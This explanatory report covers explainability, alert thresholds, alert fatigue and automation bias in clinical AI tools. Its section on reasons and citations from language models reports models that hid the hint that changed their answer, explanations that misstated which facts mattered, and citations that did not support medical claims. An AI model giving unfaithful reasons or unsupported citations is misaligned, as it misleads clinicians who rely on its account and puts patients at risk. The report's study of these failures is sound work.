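The patient's heart rate adds 20 points if the software enters it first and 38 if it enters his temperature first, for an average of 29. His temperature adds 10 points if entered first and 28 if entered second, for an average of 19. The physician sees "heart rate +29, temperature +19", which adds up to the 48 points between 20 and 68. She doesn't see that 18 of those points came from having both at once, because the method splits them between the two. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations, so in practice software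 estimates the values from a sample of them or uses other shortcuts.

Even a perfectly calculated attribution shows only which inputs changed the score, not whether they should have. Mr. Hale has an irregular heartbeat, which can make his heart race without any infection. If that is why his rate is 108, the 29 points are misleading, but the screen would show the same 29 points if sepsis were the cause. The physician needs an electrocardiogram and an examination to tell which it is. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on explanations in clinical decision support, warns that clinicians may mistake such correlations for causes. For example, a model might raise the score of anyone whose doctor has ordered a lactate test, because doctors order it when they already suspect sepsis.

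An accurate attribution can still miss an algorithm's most important flaw. For the cost-based algorithm, it could have correctly shown that frequent hospital visits raised a patient's score without revealing the racial bias.

Another method, LIME, fits a simple model that approximates the complex one for cases close to the patient's. Hildt describes a study that applied LIME to three models for detecting Alzheimer's disease on brain scans. Each was more than 82% accurate, but LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. A neurologist looking at one highlighted scan could not tell whether the models relied on different regions or LIME approximated some of them poorly.

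For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the output. It doesn't show what the model detected in those areas. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog had almost the same heatmap for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

### The dispute over explanation

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers of high-stakes tools should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain complex ones. If a simpler explanatory model imitated the complex one perfectly, nobody would need the complex one. If it matches only 90% of the time, it misrepresents the complex model for one patient in ten, and the physician doesn't know which one. This objection applies most strongly to methods that imitate the model, such as LIME. Exactly calculated Shapley values always add up to the model's actual score, but they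 leave out information about how the model reached it.

Rudin argues that the accuracy advantage usually claimed for complex models is often negligible when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or a laboratory result. Her best-known example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. A model with three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Long questionnaires also make errors more likely. If staff enter each of 130 items with a 1% error rate, 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

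Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. A hospital could ask for that figure in a contract today. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later review that Rudin co-wrote, states the ban more strictly, requiring anyone who deploys a black box to first prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Such proof is close to impossible, so this version would rule out nearly all black boxes, as the review acknowledges.

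The argument for interpretable models is strong for a sepsis score but weak for an assistant that answers questions in prose. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. But a short list of rules cannot replace an assistant that reads Mr. Hale's chart, searches the guidelines and suggests ceftriaxone. Medical images fall in between. Rudin accepts that deep learning performs much better on them, but argues that developers can make parts of such models interpretable without losing accuracy.

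Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, agree that computed explanations are unreliable, but they oppose making explanations compulsory and want developers to show that a tool works by testing it rigorously on patients. They think explanations can help people study how a model behaves in general, but that a clinician treating one patient has to guess whether the explanation makes sense, and will probably guess that it does if it matches what she already believes. Babic and colleagues made a related argument in *Science* in 2021, calling what users get from such explanations "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*).

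Medicine has many precedents for this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they were right to do so because it worked.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply to seven criticisms, including these. They concede that when a model highlights a kidney, a clinician can't tell whether it has recognised the kidney as one. But they point out that the inputs in a health record, unlike pixels, have a clear meaning, so if an explanation lists glucose and body-mass index, a physician can judge whether those are sensible reasons. They also reject the comparison with drugs. They think a complex AI tool is more like an X-ray machine than a pill, and only trained specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to know how the equipment can fail. Finally, they see no need to choose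 between explanation and testing, because trials are slow and expensive, and an explanation can expose an implausible model before a trial starts.

An example in Rudin's paper supports this last point. A neural network for reading chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from mobile machines. Staff tend to use those machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, so the word helped the model's predictions but held no information about the lungs. Rudin thinks that even a computed explanation would have revealed the model's reliance on the word. But it would have revealed this to the developers, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept that use of explanations. The remaining dispute is over whether showing explanations to physicians, one patient at a time, does any good.

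Explanations might help because an accurate tool achieves nothing if people ignore it. Hildt describes software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it recognised more cases than the dispatchers did, and recognised them faster. In a randomised trial with live calls, its alerts did not significantly increase the number of cases the dispatchers identified. The software gave no reasons for its alerts, and Hildt suggests that this may have contributed to the result, along with poor training and false alarms. No one has studied why the dispatchers did not act on more of the alerts. Supporters of testing can also cite the trial, since it revealed the problem without any explanation of the software's alerts.

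### Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

An experiment can show whether explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad only if some of the advice is wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), explanations made clinicians more accurate, but all the advice they received was correct. Explanations that persuaded clinicians to accept any advice would have improved their accuracy just as much.

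Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, designed a much better test. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Each saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps alongside the predictions.

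| What clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes one model that was biased towards giving patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmap highlighted bones, because low bone density is a sign of age, and left the lungs unmarked. This should have made the bias easy to spot, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

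With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2). This result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point improvement would have left clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

Later studies of heatmaps have been no more encouraging. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and in Britain sometimes interpret them. Each looked at three examinations of arms or hands, first without help, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The model had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations.

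Average accuracy on X-rays with a fracture or other abnormality was 66% without help, fell to 58% after the heatmap, and rose to 72% after the diagnosis. When the AI was wrong, accuracy had fallen by the end by 9.6 points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. Because the diagnosis always came last, the study can't show how well it would have worked without the heatmap. The conditions were also poor, with more than 40% of participants viewing the X-rays on a phone. Still, there is no sign that the heatmap helped anyone catch the AI's mistakes.

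*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, includes an experiment with more experienced readers, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction clearly improved accuracy, but the further 0.8-point gain with the heatmap could easily be chance.

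*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, compared four commonly studied influences on how clinicians perform with AI. Whether the AI was right and what clinicians thought of AI beforehand had more consistent effects than explanations or clinicians' expertise.

Most of these results concern heatmaps, which even Cinà and colleagues consider hard to interpret. The results are weaker evidence about explanations that list laboratory values, and they are no evidence against a points-based score that the physician adds up herself.

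### Reasons and citations from language models

An assistant's written reasons are easier to read than a heatmap, but the model generates them in the same way as the rest of its answer, and they may not describe what produced the recommendation. Researchers call reasons "faithful" if they match what produced the answer. To test this, they change one detail of a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the stated reasons mention that detail.

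In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. Among cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, a reader would have seen a plausible argument for the answer with no sign of what had prompted it.

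Medical questions produce similar failures. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) altered individual facts in medical exam questions and found cases where a model's explanation misrepresented which facts had affected its answer. In the Mount Sinai experiment with drug advertisements, which is more recent and closer to practice, fewer than a third of the free-text answers mentioned the advertisement. That figure slightly exaggerates the problem, since an answer that the advertisement did not affect did not need to mention it.

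Citations, by contrast, let a physician check a recommendation against its source. Mr. Hale's physician can open the guideline and see whether it recommends ceftriaxone. She doesn't need to know whether the guideline led the assistant to suggest it, because a citation is useful as long as the source supports the claim, even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

Language models often cite sources that do not fully support their medical answers. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, used software to check statements in medical answers against their cited sources. The software agreed with a group of doctors' consensus 88% of the time. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their own citations. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30%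 of individual statements had no support in the cited source.

The models in the hint and citation tests are all several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The problem persists, though. In 2026, University of Wisconsin pharmacists caught OpenEvidence misreading research. Physicians can find citation errors, but they cannot tell whether the stated reasons are unfaithful by rereading the answer. The only way to find out is to change the question and ask again.

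Written reasons also affect how much people use what they know themselves. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people recruited online played hiring managers and screened job applicants with help from a language model. They had a rating of each applicant's personality, which represented what a manager learns by meeting someone in person. Some saw only the model's recommendation, while others also saw a brief or extensive account of its reasoning. Showing the reasoning increased trust in the model and made participants rely less on their own information. The participants were not clinicians and nobody's health was at stake, but a physician who has just found Mr. Hale confused is in a similar position. A fluent page of reasons that omits his confusion could lead her to give it too little weight.

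### Reliability on similar past cases

Developers could instead tell physicians how often the tool has been right about patients like the one being treated. A physician can use that information without understanding the model, much as she uses a laboratory test whose error rate she knows.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) recommends showing physicians how accurate a tool has been on similar past cases, based on an experiment with 272 people. The article, written with several of the researchers who ran the experiment, reports that this information improved decisions, while stating the tool's overall accuracy did not. The participants were not physicians. According to the original report, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), they were American adults recruited through the website Prolific, with an average age of 37, who guessed from a short profile whether a person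 in California earned more than $80,000 a year.

The AI was right 80% of the time. To estimate where it was likely to fail, the researchers trained a second, simpler model on its mistakes. This model sorted people into groups, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about others in the same group. Participants made 40 guesses each, with these results:

| What participants saw | Correct guesses |
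|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. But the group that saw accuracy on similar people beat the group that saw only overall accuracy by 1.9 points, about one standard error, so that difference could well be chance. The AI's ordinary confidence score worked at least as well and is much simpler to produce. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately, so it may have differed from the others.

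Wang's article adds that accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this. Four of the AI's eight wrong predictions came with a suitably low reliability figure, and four with a misleadingly high one. When the figure was low, participants who saw it were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw only the prediction. When it was high, they were more likely to follow the AI, with odds about 1.9 times as great if the figure was accuracy on similar people and 2.8 times as great if it was the confidence score. The difference between these two effects was not statistically clear.

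Participants also learned after every guess whether they were right, which would have helped them judge how much to trust the figures. Physicians may wait days to find out whether they were right, or may never find out.

An AI can also explain a recommendation by showing past cases. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested a system that displays earlier X-rays with the diagnosis the AI suggested, so that the clinician can compare them with the new one. Accuracy improved, particularly among radiologists who were unsure of their own reading. Unlike heatmaps, X-rays are something radiologists already know how to judge.

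In a hospital, the hardest part would be deciding which patients count as similar. If the sepsis tool has been right about six of eight men in their seventies with kidney infections, its accuracy for that group is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%. Widening the group to 80 patients, with 60 correct, narrows the interval to between 64% and 84%, but many of those patients will have less in common with Mr. Hale. Someone also has to choose which characteristics to match, and a group matched only on age and diagnosis would not reflect how unusual a blood pressure of 112 is for him.

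## Alert thresholds and alert fatigue

An explanation helps a physician only if the tool shows her an alert to explain. In Mr. Hale's hospital, the tool shows no banner when a sepsis score is below the alert threshold of 60. The rule for choosing a threshold is simple, but it depends on a judgement about how bad different mistakes are and on whether staff still respond to the alerts they get.

### How high a risk should trigger an alert

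Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of having the condition. If he has it, an alert brings a benefit *B*, such as earlier treatment. If he doesn't, the alert causes a harm *H*, such as an interruption or an unneeded antibiotic. The expected benefit of alerting is *p* × *B*, and the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. An alert is worth sending when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

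If *B* is 19 times *H*, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Among 20 patients at exactly that risk, an alert would be right for one and wrong for 19, so the benefit and the harms would balance. The same formula can also be used to calculate the ratio of *B* to *H* from a threshold. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He therefore regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

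Researchers can estimate how often an unneeded antibiotic harms a patient and how many deaths earlier treatment prevents, but deciding how many unneeded courses to accept in order to treat one case of sepsis sooner still requires a value judgement, and reasonable people can differ widely about it. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a 2026 paper on screening for opioid misuse, treats every threshold from 5% to 50% as clinically plausible. At 5%, a missed case counts 19 times as much as a false alarm, while at 50% the two count equally.

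The physician sees only whether an alert appears. If a hospital committee raised a threshold from 5% to 20%, it would be deciding that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alert instead of 19 times, but physicians on the ward would see only that fewer alerts appeared. A single threshold also applies the same ratio to every patient, although *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes that patients and clinicians can have different thresholds. An unneeded antibiotic is riskier for Mr. Hale than for most people because several antibiotics interact with his warfarin, so weighing the harms this way would give him a higher threshold than a patient who takes no other drugs.

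The rule needs an accurate probability, and a score of 60 does not necessarily mean a 60% risk. If it did, the threshold of 60 in his hospital would imply that a false sepsis alert does one and a half times as much harm as a true one does good, which hardly anyone would accept. When the same hypothetical tool ran on an ordinary ward, only about 4% of the patients who scored 60 or more had sepsis. Before a committee can apply the rule, it has to find out what proportion of its own patients at each score have sepsis.

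Khan and Schnipper's interviews in Boston give some idea of how hospitals make this trade-off. One member of a governance group said the group leaned towards the view that "over alerting is better than under alerting". Another said colleagues feared that, without an interruptive alert, someone would miss a problem and the accreditor would cite the hospital. Clinicians also accepted false alarms for serious conditions, so the two groups did not disagree in principle. But the people who approve an alert worry about missed cases, while the people who receive it have to dismiss the false ones, so a committee can easily underestimate *H*.

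### When staff stop responding

The rule applies to each alert separately and leaves out any harm a false alert causes after someone dismisses it. If false alerts make staff less likely to respond to later ones, a lower threshold can end up helping fewer patients.

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital runs a tool on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill, and can choose between two alert thresholds.

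| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 96% |
| True alerts | 40 | 30 |
| False alerts | 95 | 38 |
| PPV | 30% | 44% |
| Share of alerts that staff act on | 30% | 70% |
| Ill patients whom staff help | 12 | 21 |

Because staff don't act on every alert, the higher threshold is better for anyone who values a true alert at 19 times the harm of a false one. Staff help 21 patients at the higher threshold, which avoids 399 − 38 = 361 units of harm after subtracting the harm of false alerts. They help only 12 at the lower threshold, which avoids 228 − 95 = 133. If staff acted on every alert, the lower threshold would be better, since its 40 true alerts would avoid 760 − 95 = 665 units, compared with 570 − 38 = 532 at the higher one. The lower threshold would help more patients only if staff acted on more than 52.5% of its alerts.

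The example assumes that staff are equally likely to act on true and false alerts. If staff could tell the two apart perfectly, they could help all 40 ill patients by acting on 30% of the 135 alerts, and the lower threshold would be much better. So a hospital needs to know whether its staff are ignoring only the false alerts or ignoring alerts in general. It can't tell from the share of alerts dismissed, which is 70% in both cases.

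### What alert fatigue is

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' attention to alerts, caused by the alerts' number and low relevance. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two ways it could arise. In cognitive overload, a clinician receives more alerts than she has time to sort into relevant and irrelevant. In desensitisation, she responds to a particular alert at first but less and less as she gets used to it. A hospital can reduce overload by removing uninformative alerts, but to reduce desensitisation it would have to retire old alerts or change how they look.

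Hospital records mostly show whether a physician accepted an alert or overrode it. When Mr. Hale's physician dismisses a warning about an antibiotic and warfarin, there are at least four possible reasons:

| Reason | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Justified override | She knows about the interaction and has already ordered extra blood tests. | Hiding the warning once she orders the tests |
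| Poor specificity | The antibiotic is an eye drop, and too little of it reaches the blood to matter. | A more precise rule |
| Workload | Another patient is deteriorating and she has no time to read anything. | More time or more staff |
| Alert fatigue | This is her fortieth warning today, nearly all the others were irrelevant, and she closes it unread. | Fewer irrelevant warnings |

The reasons for overriding an alert can overlap. Poor specificity is a fault in the alert, but over time it can also cause fatigue in the clinician. A clinician may also dismiss a warning without reading it when she would have been right to override it anyway.

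An override rate combines all of these, so a high rate alone does not prove fatigue. To show fatigue, researchers must find that clinicians respond less to comparable alerts when they receive more of them, or as time passes. *Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System*, a randomised trial, used the second approach by testing whether the difference between clinicians who received reminders and those who did not changed during the trial.

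Override rates can also misrepresent what physicians did. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, examined an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. The alert appeared when a primary care physician opened the patient's chart, and it included a ready-made prescription. Physicians overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. But in a randomised trial, 49.9% of patients whose physicians received the alert got the recommended care, compared with 34.6% of the others, and their blood pressure improved more. Many physicians apparently closed the alert and then followed its advice in their own way. Their most common reason for overriding it was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement.

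An accepted alert can be just as misleading. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* counts an alert as overridden if the physician cancels the order but reorders the same drug within 48 hours, because many physicians did this. In the blood pressure trial, physicians mistakenly ordered a drug in four cases while trying to get past the alert or complete it.

### How often physicians override alerts

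Override rates vary widely with the alert and the hospital. Ancker and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, and some later studies report even higher rates. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied drug interaction alerts in 36 Boston-area primary care practices, where an expert committee had already removed many unimportant warnings. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* examined warnings about drugs prescribed to patients with poor kidney function. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers the most severe interaction alerts at a large teaching hospital. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, analysed a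 year of allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama.

| Source | Number of alerts | Overridden | Evidence on whether the overrides were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues | 24,849 | 60% | Reviewers judged 68% of 496 sampled overrides appropriate. |
| *Understanding physicians’ behavior* | 4,120 | 78% | Reviewers judged 29% of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. |
| *Overall performance* | 38,409 | 88% | Pharmacists made a recommendation in 3% of the overrides they reviewed. |
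| Masud and colleagues | 101,492 | 99% | In 70% of alerts, the patient had already received the drug. |

Lower override rates do not necessarily mean better decisions. Physicians at the teaching hospital overrode 88% of the alerts, but the pharmacists' figure suggests that most of those overrides needed no correction. In Boston, where physicians overrode only 60%, about a third of the sampled overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. That sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so it probably overstates the problem among physicians generally. It included 14 overrides of warnings against combining trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with warfarin or a similar drug, the combination Mr. Hale's physician nearly ordered.

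Even an appropriate override can leave the patient unprotected. In 121 of the appropriate cases in Boston, the prescriber selected "will monitor as recommended" as the reason, but the charts showed monitoring in only 35.5% of them. A committee that relied on the stated reasons would have thought these patients were safe. Prescribers may not choose their reasons deliberately, since physicians in Alabama told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alert and pick any reason, such as the default.

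Some evidence suggests that physicians consider the patient when deciding whether to override an alert. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that physicians in one emergency department overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts. The rate was 57% for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. This difference would not appear if physicians automatically dismissed every alert. But it is small, and physicians still overrode more than half of the alerts for the sickest patients.

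### Whether more alerts lead to more overrides

Clinicians receive a large volume of alerts. In a study by Ancker and colleagues, primary care clinicians in New York typically received 4,227 reminders a year, about matters such as tests and vaccines, and 966 drug alerts. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. In hospitals, *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* tested an alert that invited physicians to enrol patients in a trial. Physicians saw a median of 28 other alerts on the days they received it. Khan and Schnipper cite an academic health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or roughly five seconds each, which is too short to check a chart. Sepsis scores can add many more alerts.

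The New York study is the most direct test of whether the number of alerts affects how often clinicians accept them. It covered 112 clinicians and about 1.6 million alerts over three and a half years. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, compared with 26.7% for the others. After adjustment for other factors, each additional reminder per visit reduced the acceptance rate by 30%. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders repeated for the same patient in the same year reduced it by 10%. The number of patients or visits made no difference, which suggests that the alerts themselves reduced acceptance more than general workload did.

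These results fit the overload account but don't prove it. Nobody assigned clinicians to receive more or fewer alerts, and those who received more may have had patients for whom the advice was less suitable. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were also more likely to accept reminders, which is evidence against that account.

*Understanding physicians' behavior* found a similar pattern for kidney warnings. Prescribers who triggered up to 20 of them overrode 70% on average, while those who triggered more overrode 90.5%. Here the overrides could be causing the higher number of alerts, rather than the reverse. A physician with a good reason to keep a patient on a drug may see the same warning, and override it, at every renewal, which would raise both her number of alerts and her override rate without any loss of attention.

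The evidence for desensitisation is mixed. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found an early peak and decline in only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and the decline probably occurred because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and the same paper cites an earlier study in which responses to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* reports that overrides increased over 18 months at one hospital, with the largest increase among doctors who received the most alerts.

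Reviews can misreport these findings. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) cites the Boston study as evidence that British nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift became less vigilant. That study analysed the records of American prescribers and did not count alerts per shift.

### Reducing the number of alerts

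#### Removing low-value alerts

Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed physicians and dentists at Gunma University Hospital in Japan. Of the 150 prescribers who answered, 76% found alerts useful, but 81% said there were too many, and 55% sometimes dismissed them without checking their content. Only a quarter of those invited took part, and people annoyed by alerts may have been more willing to reply.

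The hospital then removed two kinds of alert. One only said that a drug was "powerful". The other appeared when a prescription contained seven or more drugs, a number that reduced the hospital's payment. Together they had interrupted physicians about 13,000 times a month. The paper's abstract reports no significant change in prescribing, but its results show two small ones. The share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point, and the trend in prescriptions for powerful drugs turned downwards. The researchers saw no harm to patients from the change. The rise in long prescriptions suggests that the second alert had been discouraging a few of them, so removing it had a small downside. The study measured only these two prescribing rates after the change, so it can't show whether physicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

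In a better test, reported in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024) randomised the order in which nine Dutch intensive care units switched to a system that warned only about high-risk drug interactions. Among 9,887 patients, the switch reduced the rate of high-risk combinations by 12% (95% confidence interval, 5% to 18%). Only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so the result combines the effect of removing poor alerts in some units with that of introducing good ones in others. The main outcome was the combinations patients received, not the injuries that followed. Still, the trial is strong evidence that a short list of warnings can improve prescribing.

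Acceptance rates are a weak measure of whether removing alerts has worked. Suppose physicians accept seven of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that nobody accepted. The acceptance rate doubles to 14%, although physicians accept the same seven alerts as before. A fall in the override rate therefore doesn't show that physicians are paying more attention. To find that out, the hospital has to count how many important alerts led to action before and after the change.

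In Alabama, only 9.7% of allergy alerts concerned the exact drug recorded as the allergen; the rest concerned related drugs. In 52% of allergy alerts, the patient had received the drug after staff recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that hospitals could hide between 52% and 70% of allergy alerts by checking whether the patient has received the drug before. The lower figure is safer because it excludes patients who received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, and who may have reacted to that dose. Even a later dose doesn't show that the patient tolerated the drug, so the software would ideally check that no reaction followed.

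#### Ranking alerts by severity

Another approach is to interrupt physicians only for the most dangerous problems. The Boston practices used three levels of alert. At the top level, the prescriber had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. At the second, she could override the alert by giving a reason. At the lowest, the warning appeared without interrupting her.

*Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes an older comparison of two hospitals. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that ranked its alerts and 34% at the one that did not. The difference is less impressive if the first hospital's top alert level worked like the one in Boston, because clinicians could not have refused those warnings. Forced acceptance doesn't show whether clinicians paid attention to a warning, and it prevents physicians from overriding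 one that is wrong for their patient.

The severity ranking can also be wrong for a particular patient. According to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, the companies that supply interaction lists rate severity for generic situations because they don't have the patient's details. The paper also found no consensus on how many severity levels there should be.

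#### Alerts that do not interrupt

Some information can wait in a side panel until the physician wants it. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* evaluated an alert before and after it was redesigned to appear in such a panel. The alert fired 42,527 times a week after the redesign, up from 12,872, but clinicians clicked its link just as often, 0.67 times per patient. If an alert doesn't interrupt anyone, the number of times it fires is a poor measure of its burden on clinicians.

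Physicians may overlook a quiet warning. That matters little for an overdue cholesterol test but a great deal for Mr. Hale's drug interaction, because his physician would have ordered the drug within seconds. Better timing may help with alerts that need a response. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 study of junior doctors in Australia, participants said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Some felt no fatigue because their alerts were so poor that they didn't rely on them. A hospital that surveyed only for fatigue would have missed this problem.

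#### Machine-learned suppression

Software can also learn from past data which alerts to hide. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* examined 445 patients with implanted heart monitors, which send an alert when they detect an abnormal rhythm. After several hospitals switched on an AI filter, the number of alerts that clinicians reviewed fell 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. The filter withheld only 1,007 alerts, or 28.6% of those that would otherwise have appeared. The rest of the decline, 745 alerts, must have had a different cause.

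Claims for medication alerts are more dramatic. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that a machine-learning system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel produced close to 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules, and that its alerts were five times more clinically relevant. The article summarizes these results second-hand and presents the project as a success. It doesn't include the number of useful warnings from the old system that the new one left out.

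That number is the most important one for oversight. A physician can read an alert before overriding it, but she can't review one that the software hides. If no warning appears, she may assume the prescription is safe, even though the software may have found a problem and classified it as unimportant.

Removing a whole category of alerts creates the same gap, but people can know about it. Gunma's physicians, for example, could learn that the software no longer showed alerts for powerful drugs. With a learned filter, by contrast, the same interaction may produce a warning for one patient and not for the next, for reasons nobody can state as a rule. The filter also has its own threshold, and therefore its own ratio of *B* to *H*, which may differ from the ratio the hospital's committee chose for the original alert.

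The training data can make this worse. If a developer trains the filter to hide alerts that physicians usually override, it will reproduce their mistakes as well as their good judgement. About a third of the sampled overrides in Boston were inappropriate, so a filter trained on them would hide some of the warnings that those prescribers most needed, and hide them from more careful colleagues too. Developers could avoid this by training on reviewers' judgements of whether each alert was correct, but the reviewers would have to examine thousands of charts.

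A hospital could first test how many alerts a readable rule would remove. One such rule, "Do not warn about a drug that the patient has taken without a reaction since the allergy was recorded," might remove up to half of the allergy alerts in Alabama, and a pharmacist could check the rule in a minute. A learned filter would have to do considerably better to justify the loss of transparency.

If the hospital still wants the filter, it can first run the filter silently, so that every alert still appears and staff can compare the software's choices with what happened to patients. Khan and Schnipper report that the Boston hospital already collects data this way, usually for a few weeks, before it launches a new alert. The hospital can also exempt life-threatening interactions from the filter and list the hidden alerts where physicians can look them up.

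After launch, someone has to keep checking a random sample of the alerts the filter hides. Suppose it hides 1,000 a month, and a pharmacist reviews 60 and finds that none should have appeared. With 95% confidence, the share of wrongly hidden alerts could still be as high as about 5%, or 50 a month. To lower that limit to 1%, she would have to review about 300 and find no mistakes.

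## Automation bias

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice, and it leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the physician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, she fails to act because the tool did not prompt her. These definitions come from *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review.

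Mr. Hale's physician could make either error. She would make a commission error if she ordered trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole on the assistant's recommendation, although she knew that he took warfarin and that the two drugs interact. She would make an omission error if his sepsis score were 58, which would not trigger a banner, and she ignored his confusion, which she had seen at the bedside, because no banner appeared. Omission errors are harder to find afterwards because the record contains no bad advice.

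### Trust, anchoring and rejected advice

A physician can follow a tool that turns out to be wrong without being biased. If a laboratory test is right 99 times in 100 and nothing about the patient casts doubt on the result, acting on it is reasonable, even in the one case where it is false. Over-reliance means giving advice more weight than its accuracy and the physician's own information justify. One case often isn't enough to tell whether a physician relied too much on advice, so researchers compare people's decisions with and without advice over many cases.

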